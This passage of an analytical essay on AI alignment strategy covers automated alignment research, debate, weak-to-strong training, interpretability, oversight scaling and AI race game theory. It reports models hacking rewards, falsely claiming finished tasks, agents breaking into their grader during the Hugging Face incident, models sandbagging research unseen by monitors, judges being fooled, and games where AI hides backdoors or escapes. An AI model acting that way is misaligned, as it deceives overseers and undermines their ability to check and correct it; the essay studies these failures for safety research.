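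This is the best evidence for starting early. The method took five years to get from simulated robots to ChatGPT, which suggests that serial depth can matter more than Ord's business examples implied. The method also made chatbots much more useful, which helped intensify the race.

Early warnings did not always lead to solutions, either. Ten years after the 2016 paper, models still hack their rewards. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time.

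### What weak models could teach

Amodei's case against a slowdown in 2023 is partly about timing. He argues that the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them, whereas he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for instance, behaved in ways that nobody could have studied in a 2023 chatbot. They tried to break into the system that was grading them, and some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed.

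His own earlier work shows that researchers can learn a good deal from weak systems. The 2017 experiments used simulated robots and Atari games, which were much further from dangerous AI than GPT-4 was, yet they produced a method that companies use today. Researchers can invent a method using weak systems even if they learn little about how it will fail in a more capable model.

Amodei's better argument is that a pause in 2023 that postponed the models of 2026 until 2028 would have given researchers two more years with weak models. It would not have lengthened the time between the first models that deceive people and the first that could do catastrophic harm, unless progress was also slower after the pause. If that interval is the most valuable time for research, slowing down now is better than slowing down in 2023 would have been. The extra years would still have been useful for training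 researchers and writing tests, which Ord would count among the best uses of early time.

### Handing the research to AI

By 2023 some researchers hoped that AI would do most alignment research. In July of that year OpenAI created a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, promised it a fifth of the compute the company had secured by then, and set a goal of solving the main technical problems in four years. The team's plan, which Carlsmith quotes, was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work.

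The team lasted less than a year, and OpenAI disbanded it after Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike said that the team had struggled to get compute and that safety had taken second place to products. This shows that a company can fail to provide the resources such a plan needs, though it is little evidence about whether the plan was technically sound. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he continued to work on automating alignment research.

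In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith argues for a similar goal, an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), which is AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He reasons that building this system, which is less capable than a superintelligence, is no harder than working out how to align a superintelligence without AI help, and may be easier. People might therefore be able to build it first and then align a superintelligence with its help, even if they could not have done so by themselves.

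Carlsmith also thinks people may have little choice but to use AI for alignment research. If AI greatly speeds up capabilities research while slow and scarce humans do all the safety research, he expects disaster unless the safety problem turns out to be small or people hold capabilities back. He thinks any AI that could escape human control could probably also do excellent alignment research, partly because it would eventually need to align its own successors. The difficulty is getting it to do that research safely for us.

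Carlsmith is most hopeful about research that people can check by experiment or mathematical proof. AI systems could do a huge amount of this, including work on better ways to check AI. People could then use those methods on questions that experiments can't settle directly, such as whether an argument about a future superintelligence is sound. He calls work on these questions conceptual research and compares it to philosophy, where people have a much poorer record of reaching agreement.

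### What the experiments found

Most experiments so far have tested AI on research that is easy to score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one, a problem that resembles humans supervising a superintelligence. They scored each method by how much of the gap between the two models it closed. If the weak model gets 60% of answers right, and the strong one would get 80% right if trained on correct answers, a method that brings the strong model to 75% has closed three-quarters of the gap.

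Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and closed 23% of the gap. The nine agents closed 97% in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. They made faster progress when the researchers gave each one a different direction to explore, because otherwise they soon settled on a few similar ideas.

The 97% probably overstates what the agents discovered. They could submit any number of answers and see each score, and they used this to pick out lucky runs. On a set of mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, which let them score well without solving the problem they had been given. The best method also worked on new mathematics and coding data, but another worked only on the mathematics. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods in Anthropic's production training, on Claude Sonnet 4, the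 improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

Anthropic later gave Claude ten alignment failures to fix, such as deception, flattery and violations of privacy. Claude searched the literature, proposed a fix, trained a small model with it and tested the result, then repeated the process. Across the ten failures, it closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. The best fixes also worked on tests that Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

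On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average, while proposals from six experienced researchers closed 20%. But Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. The human researchers had at most eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, whereas Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run. The experiment is much better evidence for the value of automated trial and error than for Claude having better ideas than a good researcher.

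Anthropic also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This is close to what advocates of automated alignment want, which is for weaker models to help align stronger ones. However, the two models were fairly similar in ability, and Anthropic did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

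AI has done worse at finding major new ideas. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave frontier models thousands of dollars' worth of computing time to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the improvement in that paper. The test was about capabilities research and used only one paper for comparison, but alignment research will need new ideas too.

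### How much AI speeds up AI research

The time available for alignment research depends on how much AI is speeding up AI development, and the companies' evidence on this is mixed. Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report on its newest model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole. AI was automating some parts of the process, but people were still involved. Automating some parts may not speed up the whole much, just as faster drug discovery would not shorten clinical trials, because running experiments and deciding what to try next could still hold back progress.

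At the end of November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the company's recent progress. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that the company had released four versions of Gemini 4 in about five weeks, but that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process ran without people. AI may have become more useful between the two statements. They may also describe the same situation differently, since AI can help greatly with many parts of the work before it changes the overall rate of progress. The report's finding was about that overall rate, so it is the better evidence for October.

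The estimate for Anthropic is higher. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusually close access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.

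Anthropic may be speeding up more than Google, or the two assessments may differ because they used different measures of progress. A doubling now also does not show that AI will take over the whole process. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues) describes a workshop on the subject where researchers disagreed about whether full automation was on the way.

### When people have to check the work

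Suppose that making superintelligence safe takes 1,000 person-years of research, and that a team of 100 people has three years. The team alone would complete only 300 person-years of the work. AI that worked twenty times as fast as the whole team would complete all of it in six months, but much would depend on how well its work could be checked.

Now suppose people have to check some of the AI's work, and checking a unit takes half as long as doing it. The AI keeps working while the team checks, so the slower of the two determines when they finish.

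| Share that people check | Human work needed | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 6 months |
| 40% | 200 person-years | 2 years |
| All | 500 person-years | 5 years |

If people have to check everything, they miss the three-year deadline even if the AI finishes its work in a day, because the checking alone takes five years. A longer window or faster checking would help. If AI doubled the speed of capabilities research, the three years would shrink to eighteen months, and the team couldn't finish checking even 40% of the work.

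The example also suggests which early research is most valuable. Suppose 20 people had worked on alignment for the ten years before the window opened. They would have produced 200 units of research, worth only 20 after Ord's discount of nine-tenths. If they had instead found a way to halve checking time, they would have saved the later team 250 person-years, and the team could have checked everything in two and a half years. That is a strong reason to work early on ways of checking AI, provided that what people learn from weaker systems carries over.

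Checking only a sample saves time but leaves errors in the unchecked units. Suppose five of the 1,000 units contain a serious error, and people always spot an error in a unit they check. If they check a random 40%, they have about a 92% chance of finding at least one error, but only a 1% chance of finding all five. They would probably learn that the research was unreliable, but they would then have to check the rest, which would bring the total time back to five years.

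### Research that looks right

The example so far depends on people recognising an error when they see one. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that people often won't recognise errors in alignment research, even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone.

Under one plan, each generation of AI helps people estimate how likely the next generation is to be scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own goal. If the estimated risk is low enough, people deploy the new generation, which then helps to assess its successor. One overconfident estimate could lead people to use a misaligned system in all the later assessments.

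Researchers can't safely give a powerful AI the chance to cause a disaster to see whether it would. They have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much the results reveal about the powerful AI. People are often bad at judgements like this. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, on little evidence, that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and new theory corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues fear that alignment researchers might discover a comparable mistake only after deploying a dangerous system.

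They expect AI to make this problem worse. When developers train AI to produce research that people approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be ones people don't notice. OpenAI saw a simple version of this in 2017, when a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object only appeared to do so, by putting its hand between the object and the camera. AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. In one of Bowkis and colleagues' examples, an AI gives a test for scheming a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested.

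Even sound studies can mislead people who combine them badly. Suppose ten studies suggest a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten. Studies by copies of the same AI are especially likely to share assumptions, and people may not know what those assumptions are.

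A scheming AI could also sabotage research or hold back good ideas. *Automated Researchers Can Subtly Sandbag* (Gasteiger and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reported that models could deliberately underperform on research tasks without a simple AI monitor noticing. In its later experiment with the ten alignment failures, Anthropic had another model read about 1,600 records of the agents' work and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them, or 2.4%. The company thinks it caught most of the cheating, because the agents still tend to reveal such attempts in their written reasoning, but it warns that future models may not.

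Carlsmith accepts most of these dangers but thinks people have a real chance of overcoming them. Besides reading each piece of research, they can study the AI that produced it, for example by testing it on questions where they know the answer and learning how its behaviour changes on harder ones. He adds that unreliable research is a problem in many fields, including capabilities research, so companies have a commercial reason to solve it.

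That reason may not be strong enough. Capabilities research is often easier to check, and companies can usually try again after a mistake. They could therefore automate it well before they could trust AI with the harder parts of alignment. Carlsmith recognises this, and worries that better methods of checking might come too late.

Researchers can measure some of these problems before they hand alignment research over to AI. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving an AI research questions that people answered only after the model's training data ended, then comparing its conclusions with theirs. They also suggest that one team ask an AI to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. If the second team missed many errors, developers would have a strong reason not to hand over the research yet. Finding nearly all of them would be weaker evidence of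 safety, because a more capable AI might hide its errors better.

Automated research could also be useful without solving alignment. Carlsmith points out that AI could help gather evidence that a system is dangerous, or that alignment is too hard to solve in time. Such evidence is often easier to check than a claim of safety. If an automated researcher finds a situation in which a model reliably sabotages its overseers, people can repeat the experiment, and confirming the result would give them a much stronger case for slowing down or stopping.

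## Whether alignment methods keep working as AI grows stronger

Alignment research, whether done by people or AI systems, has to produce methods that work on systems more capable than today's. Developers now align models mainly by rewarding behaviour that a human judge, or an AI standing in for one, approves of. This works as long as the judge can tell good work from bad.

### When the judge can't tell

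*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how people can supervise them. People can demonstrate the easiest tasks, such as labelling a photograph, for the AI to copy. Other tasks are too hard for people to do, but they can still recognise success, as they did with the simulated robot's backflip in 2017. In the hardest cases, people can't tell whether the result is right even after looking at it. For example, a large program might contain a flaw too subtle for any reviewer to notice.

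Training on approval goes wrong in the hardest cases because it rewards whatever the judge approves, including mistakes. Suppose a model can solve 40% of a set of programming problems if it tries. The judge approves 95% of its correct programs and 20% of its failures, so the model earns approval half the time when it tries. If it instead puts its effort into making programs look right, and the judge approves 60% of those, training will push it towards doing that, even if it had no prior wish to deceive.

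Researchers call this judge hacking, and they can produce it in small experiments. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes experiments on 12 pairings of a model and an AI judge, in which the model's only reward was the judge's approval. Approval rose in all 11 pairings where the researchers recorded it, but accuracy on new problems never rose by more than about four percentage points. One of the models gained about five points when the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, so the judge had been limiting that model's improvement. Models fooled the better judges to a lesser degree. But these judges were at least as capable as the models they judged, and people supervising a superintelligence would not have that advantage.

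Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* compares people overseeing advanced AI to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some applicants want to help, some want to please the child, and some want to steal the company. All of them could pass any interview the child is likely to devise. Even an honest test of an applicant's behaviour might not reveal how they would act once in charge.

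### What would count as solving alignment

Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, sets four conditions for a solution:

- **Safety:** people avoid a loss of control, in which AI systems that seek power against their makers' intentions end up dominant.
- **Benefits:** people gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence, such as cures for diseases, whether or not they choose to use them.
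- **Creation:** people build superintelligent AI agents.
- **Elicitation:** people can safely get those agents to use their main beneficial abilities.

A successful halt would meet the first condition but not the third, so Carlsmith would say it avoided the problem. If people built superintelligent agents but could safely use them only for a few tasks, such as mathematics, he would say they had handled the problem without solving it. He thinks both should remain options. People might get most of the benefits without superintelligent agents, for example by using many fast AI systems that are only slightly more capable than humans.

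Carlsmith's definition is less demanding than what people often mean by a "scalable" solution. It requires only that people reach one superintelligence they can safely use, not that their methods work on every AI anyone could ever build or that the same method works at every level of capability. That superintelligence could then help them work out how to align the next. If it couldn't find a way, he argues, people would not have found one by planning further ahead.

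A developer could meet all four conditions and still be too late, because a less careful developer's system might already be out of control. The definition also leaves open how people would know they had met the elicitation condition. A superintelligence holding back its best work on alignment might look much like one that had done all it could.

### Debate

*Confirmation bias* (2025) lists several proposed forms of scalable oversight, including debate and having a model criticise its own work. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an encouraging early experiment in which people answered difficult questions with help from a chatbot that often made mistakes. They did substantially better than they did alone, and better than the chatbot did alone. They evidently caught some of its errors, but a more capable system might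 make errors that they couldn't catch.

Debate uses a second AI to look for those errors. In the simplest version:

1. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, see the same question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements about the answers.
4. A person reads the statements and picks the AI that said the most useful true things.
5. That AI wins and the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

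The debates are meant to train the AIs. Once they have learned that false answers lose, people can use their answers without holding a debate each time.

Irving and colleagues give the example of a person asking where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The person didn't know either fact at the start, and never has to compare every possible destination. The debate follows one line of argument until it reaches a fact the person can judge.

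All of this assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues say that experiments are needed to settle whether this is true in any particular setting. The assumption could fail if people find a simple falsehood more convincing than a complicated correction.

They also proved a result about how much debate could achieve in principle with a simple computer program as the judge. A judge that can only check finished answers can supervise problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify, while a judge that can watch two perfect debaters can supervise any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

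Suppose Alice must say how many prime numbers there are below a trillion. The answer is 37,607,912,018, but nobody could count them by hand. If Alice gives the wrong total, she must then say how many primes are in each half of the range, and at least one of those counts must also be wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, and Alice has to divide it again. After about 40 rounds, only one number is left, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

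Bob can win this debate only if he knows which half is wrong. The proof assumes he has unlimited computing power, which no real AI has. A dishonest Alice could break an easy question into parts so difficult that Bob can't find the false one, even if both of them know there is one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has appeared in experiments as well as in theory.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules. Alice still divides her claim into smaller ones, but Bob now only has to estimate how likely each is to be true, rather than find the flaw. Alice then has to choose one of his estimates and say whether it is too high or too low, and they debate that claim further. If she has hidden a flaw so well that neither of them can find it, Bob can give low estimates and she can't show that any particular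 one is unreasonable. Similarly, a code reviewer can often tell where bugs are likely without finding one, and can ask the programmer for more tests.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Bob can win on average with about as much computing effort as a dishonest Alice. An honest Alice can also win, but only if she can find a "stable" argument, one that still holds when Bob's estimates change slightly. Suppose her argument has 100 independent steps and fails if any of them is false. If Bob thinks each step is 99.9% likely to be true, the whole argument is about 90% likely to be right, but if he lowers each estimate to 99%, that probability falls to 37%. The new rules would therefore reject some long but correct arguments.

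Failing that way is safe, but it could make debate much less useful for research that needs long chains of reasoning. Three of the researchers also found an error in the definition of stability in the first version of the main theorem, and fixed it in a revision dated July 2026. Both versions of debate depend on a person being able to judge the small questions at the end. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that people can do this for fuzzy tasks, where they may disagree about the small questions too.

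Experiments on debate between language models have given mixed results. In 2024 one team found that debate helped judges who couldn't see a text the debaters had read, while another found little or no benefit when the judge could see everything. In the first case, debate may have helped mostly by passing on information from the text.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested the harder case, in which the judge can see the whole problem. A strong model answered programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. For three of the five pairs of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points over judging with only the strong model's output. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong answers, which matters because rewarding a wrong answer teaches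 the model to repeat it.

Debate made no difference with the other two pairs. Elasky and colleagues found that it helped only if the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. One of the judges that didn't benefit did its own checking in at least 67% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in at most 31% with one. It had started to summarise the argument instead of testing it. People might do the same if a very capable critic was usually right.

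Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds added nothing. In the theory, debate is powerful because many rounds narrow a dispute down. The answers in this experiment may have been so short that one criticism was enough, so the result doesn't refute the theory, but it provides no evidence that many rounds help, which is the part of the theory that matters most for superintelligence.

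The best format may also depend on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a method in which two AIs work through their disagreement cooperatively. On average, the weakest judge did 6.3% better with cooperation than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. Weak judges apparently found it easier to check an agreement reached in small steps than to choose between two sophisticated arguments. People supervising a superintelligence would be weak judges, so cooperation might suit them better, but two misaligned AIs could also cooperate to mislead their supervisors.

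Elasky and colleagues tested only whether debate improves a judge's verdicts, and did not train a model on those verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tests such training. One AI writes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies, and an AI judge gives the reward. This reduced reward hacking, which is encouraging for debate as a training method, but the result does not show that debate eliminates the problem.

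### Weak-to-strong training

Weak-to-strong training relies on what the stronger model already knows. In 2023 OpenAI researchers led by Collin Burns proposed a way to study this before superintelligence exists. Since nobody can yet test how well people would supervise a system far more capable than themselves, the researchers let a weak model supervise a stronger one:

1. They train a weak model on correct answers. It becomes the supervisor.
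2. The supervisor labels a new set of questions, making some mistakes.
3. They train a strong model, the student, on those labels.
4. They train another copy of the strong model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done. Its score is the strong ceiling.

They then calculate how much of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling the student closed, as Wen and colleagues later did for their automated researchers' methods:

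performance gap recovered = (student score − weak supervisor score) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor score)

Suppose the supervisor gets 62% of new questions right, the student gets 74%, and the ceiling is 86%. The student gained 12 points out of a possible 24, so it recovered 50% of the gap. A result of 0% would mean the student was no better than its supervisor, and 100% would mean the supervisor's mistakes had done no harm.

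The percentage can make a small gain look large. If the supervisor scored 84% and the ceiling was 86%, a gain of one point would also count as recovering 50% of the gap. A student that recovered 90% of the gap might still fail on the questions where a mistake is most dangerous, because the percentage doesn't depend on which mistakes remain.

*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, summarizes the main finding of the 2023 work as strong models consistently outperforming the weaker models that supervised them. This is possible because a strong model has already learned a great deal before it is trained on the supervisor's labels, so the labels only have to indicate which of its abilities to use.

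Whether a supervisor can train a more capable student to answer correctly depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. If the supervisor mislabels 20% of answers at random, the student can't predict which ones, and the simplest rule that fits most of the labels is to give the right answer. But if the supervisor always approves wrong answers that sound confident, the rule "give the answer the supervisor would approve" fits the labels better than "give the right answer", and a capable student may learn that rule instead. People often make this second kind of mistake because they share blind spots.

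These experiments also differ from the real problem because today's strong models learn from text by people who understood the subjects being tested, so the right answers may already be easy for the model to find. A superintelligence would have to give honest answers about things no person has ever understood. Nobody could calculate how much of the gap it had recovered, because the formula includes the strong ceiling, which can't be measured without correct answers.

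A high score does not guarantee that a method is useful. The automated researchers scored 97%, but one of their leading methods made no measurable difference in production training.

### Looking inside the model

Debate and weak-to-strong training both judge a model by its answers. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, could provide a separate check. If researchers could find a model's beliefs in its internal activity, they could compare those beliefs with its statements to detect lies.

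Cold Takes distinguishes several levels of AI mind-reading. Basic mind-reading would let researchers tell whether a model was being deceptive or had an unintended goal. A more advanced form would let them follow its reasoning in detail and find out how the goal arose. They might eventually change its goals directly rather than through trial and error in training. The essay estimates only about a 50% chance of achieving even the basic form if transformative AI arrives in less than ten years.

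A neural network consists of many simple units called neurons. Some respond mainly to one concept, but others mix several unrelated ones, which makes them hard to interpret individually. According to Cold Takes, researchers had decoded only parts of AI systems, or all of very small, deliberately simplified ones. Decoding could become harder as systems grow, or easier if AI helps with it.

Even if researchers knew what every neuron did, they might not know the model's goals. A plan to deceive people could involve thousands of neurons that each do something harmless, just as a company can commit fraud even though most of its departments are honest.

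Even a good lie detector would leave some risk. Suppose a detector catches 95% of deceptive models and never flags an honest one. If half of all training runs produce a deceptive model, about 5% of the models that pass the test are deceptive. If 90% of runs do, about 31% are. So a developer who kept training new models until one passed could not be confident in that model without knowing how often training produces deceptive ones.

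Developers could also ruin the detector by using it in training. If they penalise a model whenever its internal activity looks deceptive, they may end up with a model whose activity only looks honest. According to Cold Takes, it is harder for an AI to disguise its internal activity than to deceive people with words, but the problem is still real, especially for systems far beyond human ability. It is safer to use some interpretability tools only for checking models, not for training them, although developers under pressure to release a model would be tempted to adjust it until it passed every test.

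### How oversight scales

Even if these methods work on present models, people need to know how quickly the methods weaken as the capability gap between overseer and AI grows. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this by having language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to maintain oversight and a "Houdini" tries to defeat it.

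They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which a player's expected share of wins depends on the difference in ratings:

Guard's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent, Houdini, should win half the time, and one rated 400 points lower should win about one game in 11. Each model had one rating for general ability, based on people's comparisons of chatbots, and separate ratings for playing Guard and Houdini in each game. Comparing the general ratings with the game ratings shows how much a general improvement helps each side.

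Engels and colleagues then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the AI was 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability:

| Game | What the Houdini does | Success rate of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hides among villagers while eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Argues for an assigned answer before a judge | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hides a malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
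| Wargames | Plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games, but its 51.7% success rate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by flipping a coin. More encouragingly, better models made better judges, while better debaters were no more successful at misleading them. With hidden code, by contrast, greater ability helped the attacker more than the defender, though stronger attackers gained mostly by writing malicious code that worked and were no better at hiding it.

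These success rates already assume that oversight proceeds in steps, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best chance of success. Suppose a game favours the Guard so much that it is 600 points ahead of an equally capable Houdini, and people want to oversee an AI that is 800 points more capable than their first Guard. With one step, the Guard is 200 points behind and has a 24% chance of success. With four steps of 200 points, each Guard is 400 points ahead and has a 91% chance, so the chance that all four succeed is 68%. But ten steps give only a 61% chance, because every extra step is another opportunity to fail.

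When a game favours the Houdini (the AI trying to evade oversight) over an equally capable overseer, extra oversight steps generally don't help, and people do best with a single step. So it matters a great deal whether researchers can design oversight that favours the overseer. A real developer would also use other protections, which could help.

The figures are rough. The models were only acting out deception or escape on the researchers' instructions, which may be quite different from actually trying to deceive or escape, and the games were simpler than real attacks. Engels and colleagues also assumed that the steps were independent, but in practice one corrupted overseer might help all its successors to escape, or a good one might make later steps easier. Their games used models such as GPT-4o, which are now well behind the frontier. The 2026 debate experiments used much stronger models,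 but they measured how much a critic helps a judge, so their results can't replace the success rates at a 400-point gap. They do show that a well-chosen critic can give the judge an advantage that Engels and colleagues' judges mostly lacked.

### Extending success or running out of answers

One reading of this evidence is that alignment methods are improving steadily and that researchers can extend them as models grow. Approval training went from simulated robots to chatbots. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped with the three most capable of their five pairs, which suggests it may become more useful as models improve. Students in weak-to-strong experiments outperform their supervisors, and researchers can already decode some of what happens inside models. Under Carlsmith's definition, this progress only needs to last until people have one safe superintelligence to help them. Amodei,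 who expects a great deal from an extra year or two of alignment work, has to assume something like this.

The other reading is that the methods succeed only where somebody can check the answers. Elasky and colleagues chose programming problems and puzzles because a computer can mark them, and they hypothesize that debate would also help with tasks such as designing experiments. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) likewise limits its conclusions to failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure. If this reading is right, a model could do better on every such test each year without becoming more trustworthy on the questions that matter most, such as whether its successor is safe.

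Published successes would come from checkable tasks even if the methods worked everywhere, because researchers need to know the right answer to measure success. This pattern therefore doesn't by itself decide between these readings. In most of the experiments, the judge can't reliably tell whether an answer is right, although the researchers can. The experiments are thus evidence that a judge can supervise work somewhat beyond its own ability, but they provide no evidence about work beyond everybody's ability, where the researchers would make the same mistakes as the judge.

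The record of current models gives some reason for caution about the first reading. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the models that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, so present alignment methods don't reliably work when a very capable model is under pressure to succeed. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, which helps explain why the break-in wasn't prevented but doesn't explain why the models attempted it.

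That failure doesn't prove the second reading either, because people could recognise what the models had done once they investigated, and developers can often train against failures they can recognise. The danger in the second reading is that training removes only the failures people notice, so a fall in incidents could mean either that models are becoming safer or that people are missing more failures.

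On balance, the evidence supports extending these methods to slightly more capable models at a time, with a new check at each step, but gives little support for a large jump. A critic has to be better than the judge to be useful, but the judge still has to be able to follow and test the criticism, which is harder when the gap is much wider. Even under the more hopeful reading, success depends on how far each new model exceeds the systems and people overseeing it. If AI systems began to design much more capable successors within weeks, a developer could lack the intermediate models it needed as overseers, or have too little time to find out whether they were trustworthy.

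## Whether rivals have reason to hold back

A developer that wants to advance in small steps and check each new model needs time, which it may not have if a rival is about to overtake it. Aschenbrenner thought states would race even if they took the danger seriously, because either side could gain a decisive advantage by breaking an agreement to hold back. A simple model shows when he would be right.

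### Two states and two thresholds

Suppose two equally capable states each choose whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. Winning is worth W to a state, losing is worth L, and holding back together is worth S to each. If either state races, a catastrophe worth zero to both occurs with probability p.

If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each expects (1 − p)(W + L)/2. Holding back together is better when

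p > 1 − 2S/(W + L)

A state that races against a restrained rival wins unless there is a catastrophe, so it expects (1 − p)W. Racing alone stops paying when

p > 1 − S/W

With W = 100, L = 20 and S = 50, the thresholds are about 17% and 50%. The table shows what each state can expect at three levels of danger.

| | p = 10% | p = 30% | p = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Both race | 54 | 42 | 24 |
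| It races and its rival holds back | 90 | 70 | 40 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 18 | 14 | 8 |

At 10%, both states prefer a race. At 30%, both would be better off if both held back, but each gains by racing whatever the other does. If its rival holds back, a state gets 70 by racing and 50 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 42 by racing and 14 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust can't solve it, because even a state certain that its rival will hold back does better by racing.

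At 60%, a state that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to race, since racing would get it 40 rather than 50. But it would still rather race than be left behind, so the outcome depends on what each expects of the other. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) likewise says that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

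The greater the danger, the less confident a state needs to be that its rival will hold back. If the danger is 60%, the state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 62% likely to do the same. If the danger is 80%, a 21% chance is enough. Katzke and Futerman (2024) conclude from this in *The Manhattan Trap* that even far from perfect checks on compliance could make cooperation possible.

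### How bad a catastrophe is

The 50% threshold depends on giving catastrophe a value of zero. That makes catastrophe only as much worse than shared restraint as victory is better, so a state would accept a coin toss between winning and extinction. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post, shows that the threshold falls as the loss from catastrophe grows. Racing alone stops being worthwhile at a 10% risk of catastrophe if that loss is nine times the gain from winning, and at 1% if it is 99 times the gain.

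*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* is partly a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who argued that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%. States can build nuclear weapons without using them, but Ash thinks that building a superintelligence and using it are the same act, so a state that had held back could not retaliate. The post answers that the threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose. That is correct, since the threshold is 1 − S/W, which doesn't include L, the value of losing. But the worse it is to lose, the more a state must trust its rival to hold back. At a 60% risk of doom, it would have to be 80% sure of its rival's restraint if losing were worth −100, compared with 62% if losing were worth 20.

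According to the post, Amodei and Musk have put the risk at 10% or more. In the original example, racing is the better choice at a 10% risk. But if catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, that risk is enough to make restraint stable. One reader replied that a leader might also value victory far more than the example assumes, because superintelligence could save that leader from dying of old age.

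### Why information can make a race more dangerous

States and companies can also choose how carefully to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

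In Armstrong and colleagues' model, success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the teams' "enmity", so at full enmity losing is as bad as a disaster. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

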